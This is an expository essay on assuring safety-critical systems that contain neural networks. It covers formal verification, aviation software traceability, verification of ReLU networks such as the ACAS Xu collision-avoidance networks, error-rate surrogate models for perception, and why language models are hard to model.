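# Modelling AI systems for assurance, and how assessment changes when behavioural models are missing

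## What traditional assurance requires of a model

In engineering, assurance is justified confidence that a system has the properties it must have, and the work of justifying that confidence. It matters most for critical systems, where a malfunction can kill people, such as flight controls, railway signals, infusion pumps and nuclear reactor shutdown systems. Engineers in these fields write down precisely what a system must do, build a description of how it behaves, and reason from that description to show that it will meet its requirements. Developers, independent reviewers or regulators then decide whether the reasoning is good enough, a process called assessment.

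A growing number of such systems contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from a written design. Most are neural networks, which pick out objects in camera images, transcribe speech or, in language models, write text and program code. Engineers mostly lack an adequate description of how these components behave, and they often struggle to state precisely what the components are required to do. How serious the missing description is depends on how the traditional procedure uses it.

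### The three inputs to verification

Verification means showing, by proof or by exhaustive analysis of a model, that a property holds in every case the model covers. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes verification as a computation with three inputs: a model of the system, S; a model of its operating environment, E; and the property to be verified, Φ. The verifier, normally a computer program, outputs yes if S satisfies Φ in E, and no otherwise. If the output is no, the verifier usually also provides a counterexample, which is a run of the system in which Φ fails. Some tools also provide a proof when the output is yes.

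Consider a car that brakes by itself for pedestrians. A camera sends images to a neural network, and when the network reports a pedestrian ahead, a conventional controller applies the brakes. Leave the network out for now and suppose that the brake signal always reaches the controller while the pedestrian is still 20 metres away. Φ is the property that the car stops before it reaches the pedestrian. S consists of the controller and the brakes, which take hold 0.2 seconds after the signal. E contains a pedestrian who stands still, a car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) or less, and a dry road on which the car can shed 7.5 metres per second of speed every second. With v for the speed, t for the delay and a for the deceleration, the distance the car needs to stop is

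d = vt + v²/(2a)

At 15 metres per second, the stopping distance is 3 + 15 = 18 metres, so the answer is yes. The distance shrinks as the speed falls, so the same algebra shows that the answer is also yes at every lower speed, without anyone having to test each one on the road. If E also includes wet roads, where the car can slow by only 5 metres per second every second, the car needs 25.5 metres to stop and the answer becomes no. The counterexample is a run in which the car hits the pedestrian at about 7 metres per second.

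The first answer was correct for every case the model covered, but the model did not cover rain. Engineers therefore have to state the conditions for which they design a system. For vehicles, these conditions, such as road types, speeds and weather, make up the operational design domain (ODD). Seshia and colleagues note that in the classic successes of verification, such as device drivers, the boundary between system and environment was well defined, and engineers could let E include more behaviour than the surroundings could produce. A yes obtained with this broader E is conservative, because it also covers behaviour that would never occur.

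S was rarely the obstacle. In most traditional applications, Seshia and colleagues write, it is "precisely known": a C program, or a circuit in a hardware description language. A programming language can have an operational semantics, a set of rules that fix how each instruction changes the machine's state. The program text then determines the behaviour, and modelling mainly means leaving out details that are irrelevant to Φ. Engineers can also build the model before any code exists. *ACCESS* (2024), a method for engineering safety-critical systems, has them draw state machines or sequence diagrams for each subsystem, in a notation with a formal semantics, and check that the design satisfies each requirement. Either way, S has to match the real system closely enough for conclusions about S to hold for the system, and some procedure has to be able to compute the answer from S in reasonable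 time.

### Three uses of the word "model"

The literature on AI assurance uses "model" for several things. S in the scheme above is a behavioural model, a description of a system from which an engineer can derive its behaviour over many inputs without running the system on each one. E is an environment model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, calls it a world model and uses it to answer questions about what would happen in the world if the AI produced a given output. An AI model is the trained network, as in "language model".

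*Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses "model" in two senses when it calls large language models "model-free", meaning that they lack an explicit model of their surroundings. In the paper's usage, any system that interacts with the world needs such a model to predict what will happen next and to choose its actions. A self-driving car builds one from sensor data as it drives, recording the road layout and the positions of other road users. That is an environment model too, but it differs from E, which a verification engineer writes in advance. Bloomfield and Rushby allow that language models may acquire implicit models of the world from statistical patterns in their training data, which would explain some of their unexpectedly good performance, but they regard implicit models as unpredictable.

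Neither usage implies that anyone has a behavioural model of the network. A developer may have the complete AI model, meaning every number inside it, and still be unable to work out from those numbers what the network will do on inputs nobody has tried.

### Failures, faults and wrong specifications

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, published by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues in 2004, sets out the terms dependability engineers use to distinguish a malfunction from its cause. A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of the error, or what investigators judge the cause to be. Suppose a programmer of the braking car types the wrong constant into the controller. The constant is a fault, and it stays dormant until the program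 uses it. The program then stores a wrong distance in memory, which is an error. If the car brakes too late as a result, that is a failure. Many errors never cause a failure, because nothing outside the system depends on the wrong value.

Avižienis and colleagues also count it as a failure when a service complies with its specification but the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. In *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, Hawkins, Habli and Kelly give the example of a Lufthansa Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in heavy rain on 14 September 1993. Spoilers and thrust reversers help to slow an aircraft on the runway but must not deploy in the air, so the software had to check that the aircraft was on the ground. In simplified form, it released the spoilers only if each of the two main landing gears carried more than 12 tons or the wheels were turning faster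 than 72 knots, and the reversers only if the weight condition held. The pilots could not override it. They had banked the aircraft against a crosswind that turned out to be a tailwind, so it came down on one side. The wheel that touched the runway slid on the water without spinning up, so neither condition held. The aircraft left the runway and struck an embankment, and two of the 70 people on board died.

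The software did what its specification required, so a verifier with a perfect S and those two conditions as Φ would have returned yes. Finding the flaw was a job for validation, which checks whether the specification captures what people need from the system in the conditions it will actually meet.

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which draws on the US Department of Defense's ethical principles for AI, defines assurance as "grounds for sufficient confidence" that a system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks while it operates within its defined scope. The framework distinguishes these grounds from stakeholders' actual confidence. A regulator can remain unpersuaded by a developer's good grounds or accept bad ones. In an assessment, people compare the grounds with the confidence stakeholders have.

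### Tracing requirements in aircraft software

Aviation has the most thorough assurance process for conventional software. Its standard, DO-178C, was published in 2011 and replaced a 1992 version. American and European aviation authorities enforce it when they certify aircraft. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes how the standard works and argues for bringing similar discipline to the documents that govern AI agents. The standard has five assurance levels. At level A, which covers software whose failure could cause a catastrophic accident, developers must link four layers of documents: system requirements, high-level software requirements, low-level software requirements, and source code.

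Developers must be able to trace every system requirement through the software requirements to the lines of code that implement it and the tests that check it. They must also be able to trace every piece of code back to a software requirement, and every software requirement back to a system requirement. Code that can't be traced to a requirement is called "extraneous", and certifiers record it as a finding even if it works perfectly. They also record a finding for any behaviour that the tests don't cover.

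In the braking car, the system requirement might be that full braking begins within 0.2 seconds of the signal. A software requirement would then set how often the controller reads the signal, a low-level requirement would specify one routine, and perhaps thirty lines of code would implement that routine, with tests to check them. Suppose a reviewer also finds a few lines that release the brakes when the hydraulic fluid overheats. There may be a good reason for them, but if no requirement covers them, nobody has asked what happens when the fluid overheats while a pedestrian is in front of the car. The developers must either write and justify the missing requirement or remove the code.

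Traceability breaks one large question, whether the software does what the aircraft needs, into thousands of small ones that a person can settle by reading, analysis or testing. Traceability alone proves nothing about behaviour. The method depends on a competent reader being able to work out what a thirty-line routine means and follow the consequences of changing one line, which engineers can usually take for granted. Zietsman also stresses that the evidence for each link must survive review by someone other than the person who produced it, which again requires that a second person can judge the same few lines.

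### The 4+1 principles

The standards for aircraft, railways, cars and industrial equipment differ considerably in vocabulary and detail. Hawkins and colleagues identified four principles that the standards share, plus a fifth that applies across the other four. These are the "4+1" principles of software safety.

Principle 1 is that software safety requirements must address the ways the software could contribute to hazards in the whole system. Some infusion pumps, which deliver drugs to patients, read a single keystroke as several, so a nurse who entered 10 millilitres per hour could get 100. A general requirement that the software be correct would not have directed anyone to that danger. Principle 2 is that engineers must preserve the intent of the requirements when they break them down into more detailed ones, which did not happen at Warsaw.

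Under principle 3, the software must satisfy its requirements. The example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999, probably because its software shut down the descent engines too early. Testers had not adequately checked how the software would respond to brief false signals from the touchdown sensors.

Principle 4 goes beyond the requirements by obliging developers to identify and mitigate any hazardous behaviour the software may have, including unintended behaviour. In August 2005 a Boeing 777 out of Perth began producing false alerts and dangerous autopilot commands. One of its accelerometers had failed about four years earlier, and the software had correctly ignored it and used a backup. When the backup failed, the software went back to the first, broken accelerometer, because it had restarted since the original fault and its design did not preserve the fault record across restarts.

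The additional principle, 4+1, requires developers to establish confidence in proportion to the software's contribution to risk. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, a hard-wired system can protect the reactor if the computerised one fails. Engineers judged the two systems to be independent, so they could accept less evidence for the software than if it had been the only protection.

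Principles 1 and 2 concern the choice of Φ, and principle 3 is the question a verifier answers. Principle 4 demands the most of a behavioural model. A test written for a requirement examines only the behaviour that the requirement covers, and no requirement covered a restart between two accelerometer failures four years apart. To find such a sequence before it happens, engineers need a description of the software that they can search for states nobody anticipated. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that the traditional methods have limits. They write that testing and analysis both leave gaps in complex software, and that formal methods, though strong on a program's core logic, leave engineers with the difficulty of showing that the model is valid.

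### How training breaks the chain

The neural network in the braking car comes about in a different way. It takes in the brightness values of an image and passes them through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds them up and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum; the last layer gives a score for the presence of a pedestrian. Developers choose the number and arrangement of the layers. They do not choose the weights, which usually start out as random numbers. They collect many images and have people label them, and a training program then runs the network on a batch of images and computes the loss, L, a single number that measures how far the scores are from the labels. For each weight w, the program calculates how L would respond to a small change in that weight, and adjusts the weight a little in the direction that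 lowers the loss:

w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. The program repeats this batch after batch, often many thousands of times, until the network does well enough on images the developers kept out of training. As Bloomfield and Rushby put it, the hope is that a system that works on its training examples will also work on all similar ones.

A requirement such as "detect pedestrians in dark clothing at night" enters this process only through the pictures and their labels. Pictures taken at night and at noon both adjust weights throughout the network, so each weight results from many small adjustments and helps judge both kinds of scene. If developers repeat the training from different random numbers, they typically get a network with similar accuracy but quite different weights. The value of a single weight therefore has no meaning that a reviewer could compare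 with a requirement. Tracing any weight upwards leads to the whole data set and the whole training procedure. The search for extraneous code fails for the same reason. A network may have learned to expect pedestrians only on pavements, for example, but there are no lines of code for that behaviour that a reviewer could find and remove.

Zietsman quotes a report from the European aviation regulator on the same difficulty: "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic." Zietsman also blames non-determinism at run time, since the same input to an AI system can produce different outputs. This explanation fits language models, where the software usually picks each word partly at random, but not the pedestrian detector, which normally gives the same score to the same image once trained. The chain still breaks for the detector, so randomness cannot be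 the main cause. Aviation regulators are now drafting separate rules for learned components.

The stopping-distance calculation for the car still holds, but it assumes that the brake signal arrives while the pedestrian is at least 20 metres away. With the camera and the network back in place, this assumption becomes a claim that the network reports any pedestrian standing in the car's path while they are still at least that far away. To verify the claim, an engineer would need an S for the network, an E that includes all the ways a pedestrian can appear to the camera within the ODD, and a Φ that separates images with pedestrians from those without. Seshia and colleagues ask what the specification of such a module could even look like. By contrast, Bloomfield and Rushby describe automatic braking that uses a simple sensor, such as radar, as basically a classical control system, for which strong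 assurance is feasible within narrow conditions.

### The claim that adequate models are missing

Joseph Sifakis shared the 2007 Turing Award for developing model checking, a method of exhaustive verification. In *Testing System Intelligence*, Sifakis (2023) attributes the absence of formal verification for neural networks to a "lack of explicit and faithful behavioral models". He thinks such models are possible in principle, because the network's structure and the function each unit computes are known. One could therefore propagate a description of the inputs through the layers to obtain a description of the outputs. In practice, he argues, the units' non-linearity and the network's overall complexity prevent this. Without a model, it is impossible to establish that all the states of a system are safe. Testing can reveal an unsafe state, but no finite number of successful runs can prove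 that there are none.

Sifakis (2026) makes the claim more carefully in the later version, *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*: "We lack mathematical models that adequately characterize the behavior of these systems". By adequate he means good enough to support the verification of properties such as safety and security. He grants that researchers have proved restricted properties of networks, such as that small disturbances of a given input do not change the output, but argues that these results do not cover the properties that matter for the system as a whole. For safety-critical systems, he cites failure rates of about one in a hundred million hours of operation, which he says AI components alone cannot currently guarantee.

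The 2026 wording is the better one to test. In 2023 Sifakis also wrote that neural networks could not at present be validated by reasoning at all, which was too strong even then, since researchers had been verifying properties of small networks since at least 2017. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that work but take a position close to his. They describe two perspectives on the assurance of AI. In the dependability perspective, the people who build and evaluate a critical system must understand almost completely how it works and how its designers have dealt with its hazards, and a trained network cannot be understood that well. In the trustworthiness perspective, developers can gain some assurance about a network directly, by analysing, testing or restricting it. Bloomfield and Rushby see a continuum between the two, and people with either perspective could accept Sifakis's sentence while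 disagreeing about how much assurance is possible without a behavioural model.

His thesis describes the present state of knowledge, so someone could refute it by producing an adequate model. For the pedestrian detector, an adequate model would let an engineer derive, without running the network on each image, that the brake signal comes at 20 metres or more in every scene the ODD allows.

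## Why a neural network's weights do not serve as a model of its behaviour

There is an obvious objection to Sifakis's thesis: anyone who holds a trained network already has a complete mathematical description of it. The arrangement of the layers and the values of the weights determine the output for every possible input. In one of the most common designs, each layer computes

v′ = ReLU(Wv + b)

Here v is the list of numbers from the previous layer, W is the table of weights, b is a list of constants that training also sets, and v′ is the list passed to the next layer. ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the function max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The network applies this rule anywhere from a few to a few dozen times. In the scheme of Seshia and colleagues, a C program counts as a precisely known S, and the weights are at least as precise.

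A neural network's weights can describe it completely without helping anyone predict its behaviour. A list of the position and speed of every atom in a car's brakes would also be complete, but no engineer could work out a stopping distance from it.

### What engineers need from a behavioural model

In the braking example, the stopping-distance formula, d = vt + v²/(2a), covers every speed up to 15 metres per second in one line of algebra, and anyone can evaluate it quickly. An engineer can also combine it with other models, taking the delay t from a model of the controller and the deceleration a from a model of the tyres and the road, then comparing d with a model of where pedestrians stand. The formula uses metres and seconds, as the requirement does.

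A behavioural model must cover whole classes of input, be tractable, combine with models of other parts of the system, and use terms in which people can state requirements. A network's weights meet some of these criteria better than others, and much of the disagreement about whether a network can be its own model comes from people using different criteria.

### The argument that a network can only be run

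Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, makes the strongest claim against treating the weights as a model of the network's behaviour. In Worden's account of engineering, designers have an input-output theory of each device, which predicts its output for any given input, and they use tests to check that theory. Ten successful tests are weak evidence about thousands of future uses unless they confirm a simple theory that also covers the untested cases.

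Worden illustrates this with a program that multiplies integers by looking up the answer in a huge table of stored products, whose origin nobody knows. The program passes 120 tests, but since the only theory of the program is the table itself, the tests confirm only 120 entries. Worden thinks a large network is in the same position. Its theory would be a catalogue with billions of entries, each giving the strength of one connection between two units. Predicting an output from the catalogue would amount to running the network on that input. Worden adds that this is "not just a limitation of today's engineers", and that a superintelligence could not overcome it either.

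The length of the catalogue does not establish this, because a long description may have a short equivalent, and a machine may be able to check that the two agree. For example, a table of all the products of two whole numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries, but a short program can compare each of them with the result of ordinary multiplication. If they all match, the theory "this device multiplies" covers the entire table. Worden's reason for thinking that this cannot happen with networks is that an arbitrarily small change in the input might completely change the output.

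A ReLU network's output scores vary continuously with its input, and its weights set an upper limit on how fast they can change. That limit may be much too high to be useful, and when two scores are close, a tiny change in the input can still change the decision from one label to another. But whether this happens within a given region of inputs is a mathematical question about the weights, and researchers have written programs that answer it.

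### Bounding the output and splitting cases

A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show how these programs work:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose that x can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and that the property to verify is y ≤ 1.5. There are infinitely many values of x, so running the network on each of them is impossible. Interval bound propagation pushes the whole range through the network in one go:

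1. x lies between −1 and 1, and so does −x.
2. ReLU replaces the negative part of each range with zero, so ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) both lie between 0 and 1.
3. The sum of two numbers between 0 and 1 lies between 0 and 2, so y ≤ 2.

This bound is correct for every input, but it is too loose. For y to reach 2, x would have to be 1 and −1 at the same time. The calculation allows this because it treats the two units as if they had separate inputs. A verifier with only this bound can neither prove that y ≤ 1.5 nor produce a counterexample, so it has to report "unknown".

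Splitting the problem into cases restores the connection. If x ≥ 0, the first unit outputs x and the second outputs 0, so y = x, which is at most 1. If x < 0, the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs −x, so y = −x, which is also at most 1. The true maximum is 1, and the property holds.

The two cases also show that y is the absolute value of x, which is a short theory of this network. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) uses the same network as its running example. Although the network has only four weights, the paper wrongly describes the output as always identical to the input. The paper's own equations give that result only when the input is zero or more.

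Case splitting can require a lot of computation. Each ReLU has two modes, passing its input on or outputting zero, so n of them have up to 2ⁿ combinations. In the example, the sign of x settles both units at once, so only two of the four combinations need checking. With 300 ReLUs, there could be up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every instance.

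Fortunately, most combinations never have to come up. If the bounds show that the input to a ReLU is positive throughout the region in question, the unit has only one possible mode there and the verifier need not split on it. Tighter bounds therefore save splits, and the best current tools get them by keeping track of straight lines as well as plain numbers. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines gives

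y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1

The x terms cancel, which gives the exact maximum without any splitting. In deeper networks, the gaps between the lines and the true functions build up from layer to layer, so the tools still have to split. They compute bounds, and where these are too loose to settle the property, they divide the problem in two and bound each part again, a procedure called branch and bound. They divide it by fixing the mode of one ReLU or halving the range of one input. Most tools also search directly for an input that violates the property, because one counterexample is enough to disprove it.

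### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

Before 2017, the dedicated tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Reluplex extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities, to handle ReLUs. It adjusted values to satisfy each ReLU and split into cases only when the adjustments kept failing. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs, the bounds fixed the modes of all the rest.

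They tested it on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system takes the distance and angle to another aircraft, that aircraft's heading and the speeds of both, and advises "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory in certified aircraft hardware. An array of 45 networks totalling less than 3 megabytes could replace the table. Each network has five inputs, five outputs and 300 ReLUs. Assessors had previously tested collision-avoidance logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of encounters can rule out a wrong output for inputs between those tested.

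One of the properties was that when an intruder is far away and much slower than the aircraft itself, a network's score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold, where a lower score means better advice. Reluplex proved this for 41 of the 45 networks and ran out of time on the other four. The proofs took 394,517 seconds in total (about four and a half days) and more than 1.5 million splits. Reluplex also proved that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an intruder directly ahead.

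A related property failed on 35 networks. It required that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice for a distant, slow intruder. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The verifier's result was correct, and the fault was in Φ. Reluplex also used ordinary floating-point arithmetic for speed, and its safeguards against rounding errors did not guarantee that its proofs were sound.

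Nine years later, Worden writes of neural networks: "There is no deductive way to prove any general property of the device". The ACAS Xu proofs are counterexamples, since each establishes a property for infinitely many encounters without anyone having to run the network on them. This reduces the argument to a claim about scale.

### What verifiers could prove by 2026

Since 2020, researchers have compared tools for verifying neural networks in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost. In 2025, eight teams competed on 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets, with 3,618 problems in total (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026,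 *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. In the main track, it settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

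Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, and one of them, PyRAT, took less than three seconds on most. In 2017, Reluplex took an average of 2.7 hours on each network for which it proved the property about distant intruders. The 2017 time-outs were therefore due to the software and hardware of the day. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on six of the problem sets.

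| Networks | Weights and other parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice is appropriate over ranges of distance, angle and speed | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | System stays safe from every state the certificate accepts | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Aircraft taxiing controller with image generator | 203,000 | Output stays close to a simple formula | 59 | 1 | 0 |
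| Generator of road images with distance estimator | 500,000–68 million | Estimated distance to a vehicle matches the distance requested | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to chosen pixels do not change a photograph's label | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Changing every pixel by up to 1/255 of its range does not change an image's label | 123 | 0 | 77 |

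Whether a verifier succeeds depends on more than the network's size. VGGNet-16 has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Each property concerns small changes to a single photograph, in some cases to one pixel and in others to all 150,528 numbers in the image. When the inputs can vary only a little, few ReLUs can switch modes, so the verifier has few cases to consider. The transformers belong to the same family of designs as today's language models but were deliberately kept shallow and narrow for this problem set. They have fewer than 80,000 parameters, yet the winning verifier still failed on 77 of 200 problems.

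Another tool, ACT, reported a proof for all 200. Ladner and colleagues caution against relying on that result because the proposers had filtered out most problems that have a counterexample. A tool that wrongly reports proofs could therefore go unnoticed on this set. ACT also received ten penalties for wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere in the competition.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One problem set used six image classifiers trained this way. The most accurate of the standard-width ones labelled 83.5% of its test images correctly, and a verifier could prove that 66.0% would still be labelled correctly after any change of up to 2/255 per pixel. Another network of the same design, assessed for changes of up to 8/255, labelled only 57.2% correctly, and the verifier could prove this robustness for only 35.5%. No tool settled more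 than 38 of the 60 problems from this set, although the proposer had deliberately included many that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds.

Certification is less advanced for language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related method to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, and tests whether the predicted next word stays the same when the numbers that represent the input shift slightly. For shifts within a radius of 0.002, the method certified 40% of 50 samples. It multiplies an estimated error by a safety factor of 2, chosen because a factor of 1.5 had allowed some wrong certificates and a factor of 2 produced none in the trials. This is evidence that the certificates are correct, but not proof.

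Verifiers are programs too and can contain bugs, so the competition includes some problems whose answers the organisers already know. Even α,β-CROWN received one penalty, on a set of problems in which the proposers had hidden hard-to-find counterexamples. A subtler problem is that many verification methods reason about exact real numbers, whereas a deployed network computes with rounded ones, and the two can disagree very close to a decision boundary. One long-term goal, according to Ladner and colleagues, is for every tool to output a proof that other software can check.

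As far as anyone knows, the limit that Worden describes is one of principle in the exponential worst case, but that case reveals little about the networks people actually train. Engineers verify circuits despite equally bad worst cases. The size of network and width of region that a verifier can handle have changed by orders of magnitude in nine years and are still changing. The weights of a small network with a handful of inputs now meet the criteria of coverage and tractability. The weights of large networks meet them only in small regions around particular inputs, which is what Sifakis means by restricted properties.

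### From pixels to pedestrians

One reason ACAS Xu suits verification, unrelated to its size, is that its requirements can be stated in terms of its inputs, which are distances, angles and speeds. An engineer can write "an intruder directly ahead" as a range for each input.

Networks of this kind can also be combined with models of other parts. Each control problem in the table combines a safety certificate (a function that marks out which states are safe), a controller and the equations of motion into one network. The verifier could then examine the whole bounded space of states instead of a neighbourhood of one example. The systems had two to six state variables, and α,β-CROWN settled all 12 problems.

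The taxiing controller, which steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images, comes closest to having a behavioural model in the full sense. Researchers approximated it with a set of linear formulas, each for its own region, and the competition's tools had to prove that the network's output stays within a stated margin of the formula for the relevant region. Nine tools settled all 60 problems, with 59 proofs and one counterexample. Where the proof succeeded, an engineer can reason with the formula and its margin instead of the network's 203,000 parameters. For this network at least, the researchers built the tractable theory that Worden calls impossible.

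The researchers handled the images by placing a trained image generator in front of the controller and verifying the two as a single network. The inputs to this network are the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent variation in the surroundings, all within fixed ranges. The proofs hold for every picture the generator can produce. Whether they also hold for pictures from a real camera depends on how faithful the generator is, which the proofs do not cover.

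The pedestrian detector in the braking car poses the same difficulty. Its inputs are brightness values, 216,000 of them for a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels. The requirement is about people standing in the car's path, and nobody has a formula that picks out the combinations of brightness values that show one. If engineers had such a formula, they could use it in place of the network. To join the network to the models of the controller and the brakes, they would also need an environment model that turns every scene in the ODD into the images a camera might record. The weights contain neither the formula nor the environment model, so engineers would still lack both even if a verifier could split cases instantly.

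### Replacing the network with its error rates

Another approach is to measure how often the network is wrong and put the error rates into the model in place of the network, without deriving anything from the weights. DEEPDECS, a method published by Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues in 2022, synthesises controllers with safety guarantees for systems whose perception relies on deep learning. The idea of using a simple stand-in for perception is older. *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control* (2019) describes a procedure that builds a surrogate for the perception network together with the controller, and uses failures found in simulation to correct both.

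Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, built on DEEPDECS to analyse a system that Boeing was developing to keep aircraft on the centre-line of a taxiway. Its perception network, TaxiNet, estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the line and at what angle it is pointing. A controller uses the estimates to steer, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes another image. The researchers consider formal proofs about loops like this intractable when the sensor produces images, so they replaced the camera and the network in their model with a table of probabilities.

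To build the table, they divided the aircraft's position into five classes and its heading into three: straight, left and right. They then ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images and counted its outputs. The aircraft was pointing straight in 7,035 of the images, and the network classified 4,748 of these as straight, 2,139 as left and 148 as right. Dividing by 7,035 gives probabilities of 0.675, 0.304 and 0.021. Engineers call a table of such counts a confusion matrix, and developers of classifiers routinely compile them.

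With these probabilities, the whole system becomes a Markov chain, a model that moves from state to state with fixed probabilities. At each step, the chain randomly draws an estimated position and heading using the probabilities in the table row for the true state. The controller's rules turn the estimates into an action, and simple equations of motion turn the action into the next true state. The safety properties are that the aircraft always stays within 8 metres of the centre-line and always points within 35 degrees of its direction.

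Suppose, as an example of one path through the chain, that the aircraft is on the line and pointing straight. With the published probabilities, the controller turns right about 27% of the time, mostly because the network classifies a straight heading as left. The aircraft is then to the right of the line and pointing right. From there, wrong estimates have about a 3.7% chance of leading to another right turn, which takes the heading past 35 degrees. The probability of the whole path is the product of the two, roughly 1%. PRISM, a standard probabilistic model checker, adds up the probabilities of all such paths. For a run of 30 steps, this took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop. Because the chain has so few classes of position and heading, the result demonstrates the method but does not estimate the risk on a real taxiway.

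The table has much of what the weights lack. Its size depends on the number of output classes, not the number of weights, and it combines easily with the models of the controller and the aircraft. It also uses the same terms as the requirement, which are position and heading. Its coverage is weaker, because its numbers describe the network's average performance over a set of test images. Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the images are independent samples from the conditions the aircraft will meet, and that those conditions do not change over time.

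Finite samples also leave the probabilities uncertain. The researchers calculated confidence intervals for the safety results, but within two hours they could do so only for runs of up to four steps, and they left out errors that had not occurred in the data. TaxiNet never reported that the aircraft was pointing right in the 2,101 images where it was pointing left, so the table gives this error a probability of zero. At the 95% confidence level, a true error rate of one in 700 would still be compatible with those results.

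### When errors coincide

An error rate for single images also does not show how errors are spread over time. Suppose the camera in the braking car takes three frames from when a pedestrian comes into view to when the car is 20 metres away, and one detection is enough to trigger the brakes. The network misses a pedestrian in 5% of frames. The car brakes too late only if the network misses the pedestrian in all three frames.

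If misses are independent from one frame to the next, like separate throws of a die, the probability is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 0.0125%

If misses always coincide, so that a pedestrian missed in one frame is missed in the others too, the probability is 5%, which is 400 times the first figure. Both figures, and every value in between, are compatible with the same confusion matrix. If misses never coincided, the probability would be zero.

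Independence is doubtful here because the detector gives the same answer to the same image, and frames taken a fraction of a second apart are nearly identical. Whatever caused the miss, such as a dark coat against a dark hedge or low sun on the lens, is usually still there in the next frame.

The taxiing model is built on the optimistic assumption about this question. In its published code, the chain draws new estimates at every step from the probabilities for the current state, whether or not the last estimates were wrong. It also treats errors in position and heading as independent, although the network derives both from the same picture. Păsăreanu and colleagues call this a simplification and note that a single table for position and heading together would be more precise. Such a table would still not connect one step with the next. In the path above, the 3.7% for the second wrong turn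 is therefore based on the assumption that whatever caused the network's first error no longer matters.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) partly addresses this problem by building a separate error table for each environment condition. Suppose one drive in ten takes place in fog, and the network misses half of all frames in fog but none in clear weather. The average miss rate is still 5%. If misses within the fog are independent, the network misses all three frames in 12.5% of foggy approaches, or 1.25% of all approaches, which is 100 times the figure calculated from the average rate. Separate tables capture this difference if someone has thought to include fog as a condition, but they do not show that the network may miss the pedestrian in the dark coat in every frame on a clear day.

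Testing more single images would make the 5% more precise but would not narrow the range between 0.0125% and 5%. To narrow it, developers have to record complete approaches frame by frame and count those in which the network misses the pedestrian in every frame.

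## Predicting the behaviour of general-purpose AI models

The pedestrian detector only scores images of a fixed size, yet nobody can derive how it behaves across a whole ODD. Language models take in almost any text and produce text in return, and their users decide what to do with it. Bounds, case splitting and error tables all start from a set of inputs defined in advance, and such a set is hard to define for a language model.

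### What makes a language model harder to model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token inputs. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but nobody has a formula that identifies the ones people will type. Current language models accept inputs thousands of times longer.

The output usually involves chance. For each token i that could come next, the network computes a score zᵢ, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

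pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is a setting called the temperature, and lowering it shifts probability towards tokens with higher scores. The software draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A behavioural model would have to give the probability of each kind of answer. The Markov chain for the taxiing aircraft handled chance well, but it had only 15 combinations of position and heading, whereas for a language model every different text is a new state.

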